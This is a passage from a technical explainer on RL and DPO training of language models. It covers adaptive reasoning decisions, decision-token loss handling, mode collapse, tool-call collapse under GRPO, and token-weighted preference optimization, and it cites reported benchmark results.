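| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

The model learned when to reason as well as how often. On MATH-500, choosing at random between a reasoning model and a short-answer model, with 48% of problems going to the reasoning model, gave an accuracy of only 76.1%. Training also shortened the reasoning itself, so only part of the reduction in length came from the choice of form. Every AIME answer used the long form, yet the average length fell by 61%.

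The largest loss, 4.2 points on MATH-500, occurred mostly before the reinforcement learning, when the supervised stage reduced the accuracy of long answers to about 83%.

### Freezing the decision or strengthening it

*AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem in a ByteDance model that had already learned from supervised examples when to reason before answering. After reinforcement learning on math problems, nearly all of which benefit from reasoning, the model reasoned before answering almost every question.

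They prevented this by removing the decision token from the loss:

$$L=\sum_{k\neq k_{\text{decision}}}\ell_k$$

The decision token is the first token after the tag that opens the reasoning section, where the model either starts to reason or closes the section immediately. The model could still get better at mathematics, but no reward acted directly on its choice of whether to reason.

Lou and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 everyday prompts, half of which needed reasoning. We derived the presence recall and false-addition rate below from their precision and recall figures, treating the reasoning as a component. The last four rows come from a later training stage on general data, when the reward penalized missing and needless reasoning separately.

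| Training | Presence recall | False-addition rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62% | 3% | 80% |
| Math, full loss | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| Math, decision token removed | 67% | 4% | 81% |
| General, penalties 0.1 (missing) and 0.3 (needless) | 32% | 1% | 66% |
| General, penalties 0.2 and 0.3 | 80% | 17% | 82% |
| General, penalties 0.3 and 0.3 | 72% | 10% | 81% |
| General, penalties 0.3 and 0.1 | 37% | 1% | 68% |

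Removing the token from the loss preserved the earlier balance, so the model still skipped reasoning on a third of the prompts that needed it.

The penalties had less predictable effects. Training penalized the model in the last row three times as heavily for missing reasoning as for needless reasoning, yet the model reasoned on only 37% of the prompts that needed it. On 15 standard benchmarks, the same model reasoned more often than the other three. A team that adjusts such penalties needs to measure the result on its own kind of input, because the ratio may not determine how often the model reasons.

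Lou and colleagues also tried a supervised version that wrote a sentence about the prompt's difficulty before deciding. This raised recall from 62% to 76%, with a false-addition rate of about 5%. They didn't adopt it because the extra sentence uses tokens on every prompt, and in production their chosen model reasoned on only 3% of mobile requests. The extra tokens might be acceptable for a support assistant that writes fewer and longer answers.

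#### Boosting the decision

In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead strengthened the decision token with two changes to how GRPO weights tokens. The first gave each token in an answer of length *n* a weight proportional to *n*<sup>−β</sup>, with β set to 0.4. A token in a 400-token answer then counts 2.7 times as much as one in a 5,000-token answer, compared with 12.5 times when β is 1.

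Second, they multiplied the weight of the decision token by 10. Without this boost, the ratio of long to short answers hardly changed during training. With a larger boost, the model assigned problems to the long form too early, the same fault Fang and colleagues saw with α at 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also changed how the reward favors short answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, but four are long and earn 0.8 instead of 1. The average is 0.9, so each long answer has an advantage of −0.1, and training makes its correct reasoning less probable. Xu and colleagues instead gave every correct answer a reward of 1 and added a small bonus to the advantage of the short ones, which leaves the long answers in this group with an advantage of zero. The long form still loses some probability, because the probabilities of the two forms must add up to 100%, but training no longer makes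 the reasoning itself less probable.

On three math tests, Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher on average than a version that always reasoned, and used 41% fewer tokens. When they ran Thinkless from the same starting model, it scored 1.5 points lower than the always-reasoning version and used 33% fewer tokens. The always-reasoning version seems to have had only supervised training, so reinforcement learning on mathematics could explain part of the 3.7-point gain. The comparison with Thinkless is fairer, though Xu and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

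Freezing the decision makes sense when the model already chooses well and the next stage's prompts or rewards provide little information about the choice. If the support company trained only on backup problems to improve its fixes, every message would need a verification step, so the company should leave the token after the link out of the loss. Strengthening the decision makes sense when the current balance is wrong, the prompts resemble real messages, and the reward penalizes both kinds of error. Strengthening it heavily with one-sided prompts would create a new default faster.

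The support assistant needs less correction for length than the math models because its short answers have 150 tokens and its full answers have 200. The token after the link therefore counts only 1.3 times as much in a short answer as in a full one.

### When two forms are equally good

A default can also develop when two forms deserve the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the objective of maximizing the average reward. In an idealized model of training, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes *i* and *j* changes at the rate

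$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update, so the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster.

Suppose a model uses two good forms 60% and 20% of the time, and a bad form the other 20%. In training, the good forms get a reward of 1 and the bad form gets 0. By the time the bad form has fallen to 1%, the first good form has risen to about 90% and the second has dropped to about 9%, even though both get the same reward.

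The common form pulls ahead only if some outcome is worse than the others or the reward is noisy, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the formula predicts no drift. In the example above, the drift slows as the bad form disappears, because the advantages of the good forms shrink toward zero.

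One remedy divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, with six using form A and two using form B. The reward for each A answer becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the reward for each B answer becomes 1/0.25, or 4. The group average is 2, so B answers have an advantage of 2 and A answers have −0.67. Both advantages are zero when each form makes up half of the group. A minimum value for the share keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

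On three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, models trained with the corrected reward found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for models trained with ordinary GRPO. The 44% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. The other combinations ranged from 18% to 42%, with no clear trend for group sizes above eight.

This remedy suits cases where several forms are acceptable, such as different ways to open a verification step. It could do harm where only one form is right, because an ideally trained model would produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. If a complete answer earns 1 and an answer without the verification step earns 0.5 for its correct fix, the assistant would omit the step a third of the time, whereas ordinary GRPO would push omissions toward zero. The rewards also can't be negative, since dividing a penalty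 by a form's share would punish rare forms the most.

### Tool calls that decay to nothing

Reinforcement learning can also produce a default that is useless for every input. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns. A model earned a positive reward only if it finished the whole task.

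During GRPO training, Qwen2.5-1.5B at first wrote proper tool calls and ordinary replies. Stray tool tags then began to appear in the replies, and eventually most outputs were just an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker. Counting the malformed replies during training could warn a team in time to stop before the full collapse.

The table gives average scores on the main test and on a second test with unfamiliar tools. The researchers ran the second test once in the training format and once in a new format.

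| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5, new tools | Qwen2.5, new tools and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO only | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with supervised training | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with written feedback | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The second row shows that the collapsed model could still use tools. It scored zero in the familiar format but almost as well as the untrained model in a new one. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had inflated the probability of a few control tokens in the familiar format. Changing the requested format worked like starting the answer differently in the earlier diagnosis.

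Supervised training before GRPO helped one model, but the other still collapsed. Alternating supervised training with GRPO was more reliable. In the fourth row, the supervised rounds used correct solutions to tasks that the model had failed on every attempt. In the fifth, the model also learned from another model's written comments on its attempts.

The repair taught the models to write the training format correctly but made them worse at following any other. When tested with new tools in a new format, models trained with either alternating method scored less than half as much as the untrained model. A company that expects to change its output format should include several formats in the supervised rounds.

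### Preference pairs that differ in a few tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

The reference *p*<sub>ref</sub> is usually the model before this training stage, the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to Δ. Training starts with Δ at zero and increases it by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The gradient is weighted by σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows.

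For the support assistant, an obvious pair is a full-form answer and the same answer cut off at the link. The updates cancel exactly on the shared tokens up to the link, and the answers first differ at the token that decides the form. But the preferred answer also contains the 50 tokens of the verification step, and making their wording more probable also increases Δ. If each token gains just 0.1 in log-probability, Δ rises by 5. With β at 0.5, the update then weakens to 15% of its initial strength, even if the model is no more likely to start the step.

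The company would also need preference pairs in which the rejected answer includes an unnecessary step. Otherwise the model can lower the loss most easily by adding the step to every answer.

#### Which tokens decide correctness

The "gradient dilution" that TAB-PO addresses is a version of this problem. The TAB-PO study by Fodeh and colleagues used two datasets of structured records, PV-Miner from patients' messages and SciERC from scientific abstracts. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct, such as labels and quoted evidence, made up 20.0% of the text in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. After the first difference between two records, even identical brackets and field names follow different text, so their updates no longer cancel and they absorb part of the signal.

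DPO can also make the correct answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, the rejected label 40% and other labels 10%. If training changes these to 30%, 5% and 65%, Δ rises by 1.57, and with β at 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.19. But the model may now output a label that was in neither answer.

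TAB-PO guards against this by adding ordinary supervised loss on any token of the preferred answer whose probability falls below a threshold, normally 87%. Its preference pairs contain small, realistic errors, such as a missing or unnecessary record. On the six models tested, it raised the F1 score for PV-Miner's main labels by an average of 4.5 points over supervised training alone. Lowering the threshold to 25% on one model cut that score by 19 points, so the added loss has to cover tokens the model is only moderately unsure of.

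Plain DPO lowered the score for PV-Miner's main labels in four of the six models, but on SciERC it raised the score for linking mentions of the same thing in all six. SciERC has the smaller share of decisive tokens, so that share alone doesn't predict whether DPO will do harm.

#### Weighting the decisive tokens

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) added explicit token weights in PVminerLLM2, a set of models for the PV-Miner task. Each record has a code, a more specific sub-code and a quoted span of text. They gave code tokens a weight of 2, sub-code tokens 3, quoted-text tokens 1.5 and all other tokens zero, and doubled the weight wherever the preferred and rejected records differed. Like TAB-PO, the method adds supervised loss on low-confidence tokens, and it weights rare codes more heavily, using the effective-number formula described earlier.

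These are the F1 scores for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Code | Sub-code | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (starting model) | 76.97 | 71.96 | 84.80 |
| Plain DPO | 70.24 | 64.44 | 83.27 |
| DPO + rare-code weights | 72.43 | 67.52 | 84.10 |
| DPO + token weights | 74.97 | 68.01 | 83.07 |
| DPO + loss on unsure tokens | 77.88 | 74.35 | 84.13 |
| All three (PVminerLLM2) | 81.40 | 75.46 | 85.54 |

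Plain DPO left the model worse than it started, and neither kind of weighting was enough to restore its performance. Adding a supervised loss on tokens the model was unsure about helped most. The comparison doesn't include a model trained further with that loss but without DPO, so we can't tell how much the preference pairs contributed.

The full method improved the code score by 4.43 points on this small model, but by only 0.59 on the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. The small model's recall of codes rose from 71.6% to 77.6% and its precision rose slightly, so it left out fewer codes without adding more false ones.

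These scores pool all the labels, so common ones have the most influence. Fodeh and colleagues also published the small model's scores for each code. Weighting the codes equally gives an average gain of about 7.5 points, from 66.7 to 74.2, so the pooled figure understates the improvement on some less common codes. For example, the score for patients' part in shared decisions rose from 31 to 59. But the rarest code, for clinicians' part in those decisions, reached only 46, and the code for care coordination by clinicians fell from 78 to 73.

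The score for the sub-code "build trust" fell from 50 to 33. The sub-code occurs only 37 times in the whole dataset, so a few test cases could account for the drop. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that training on easily confused pairs made the model favor a closely related label, "connection", whose score rose from 65 to 78.
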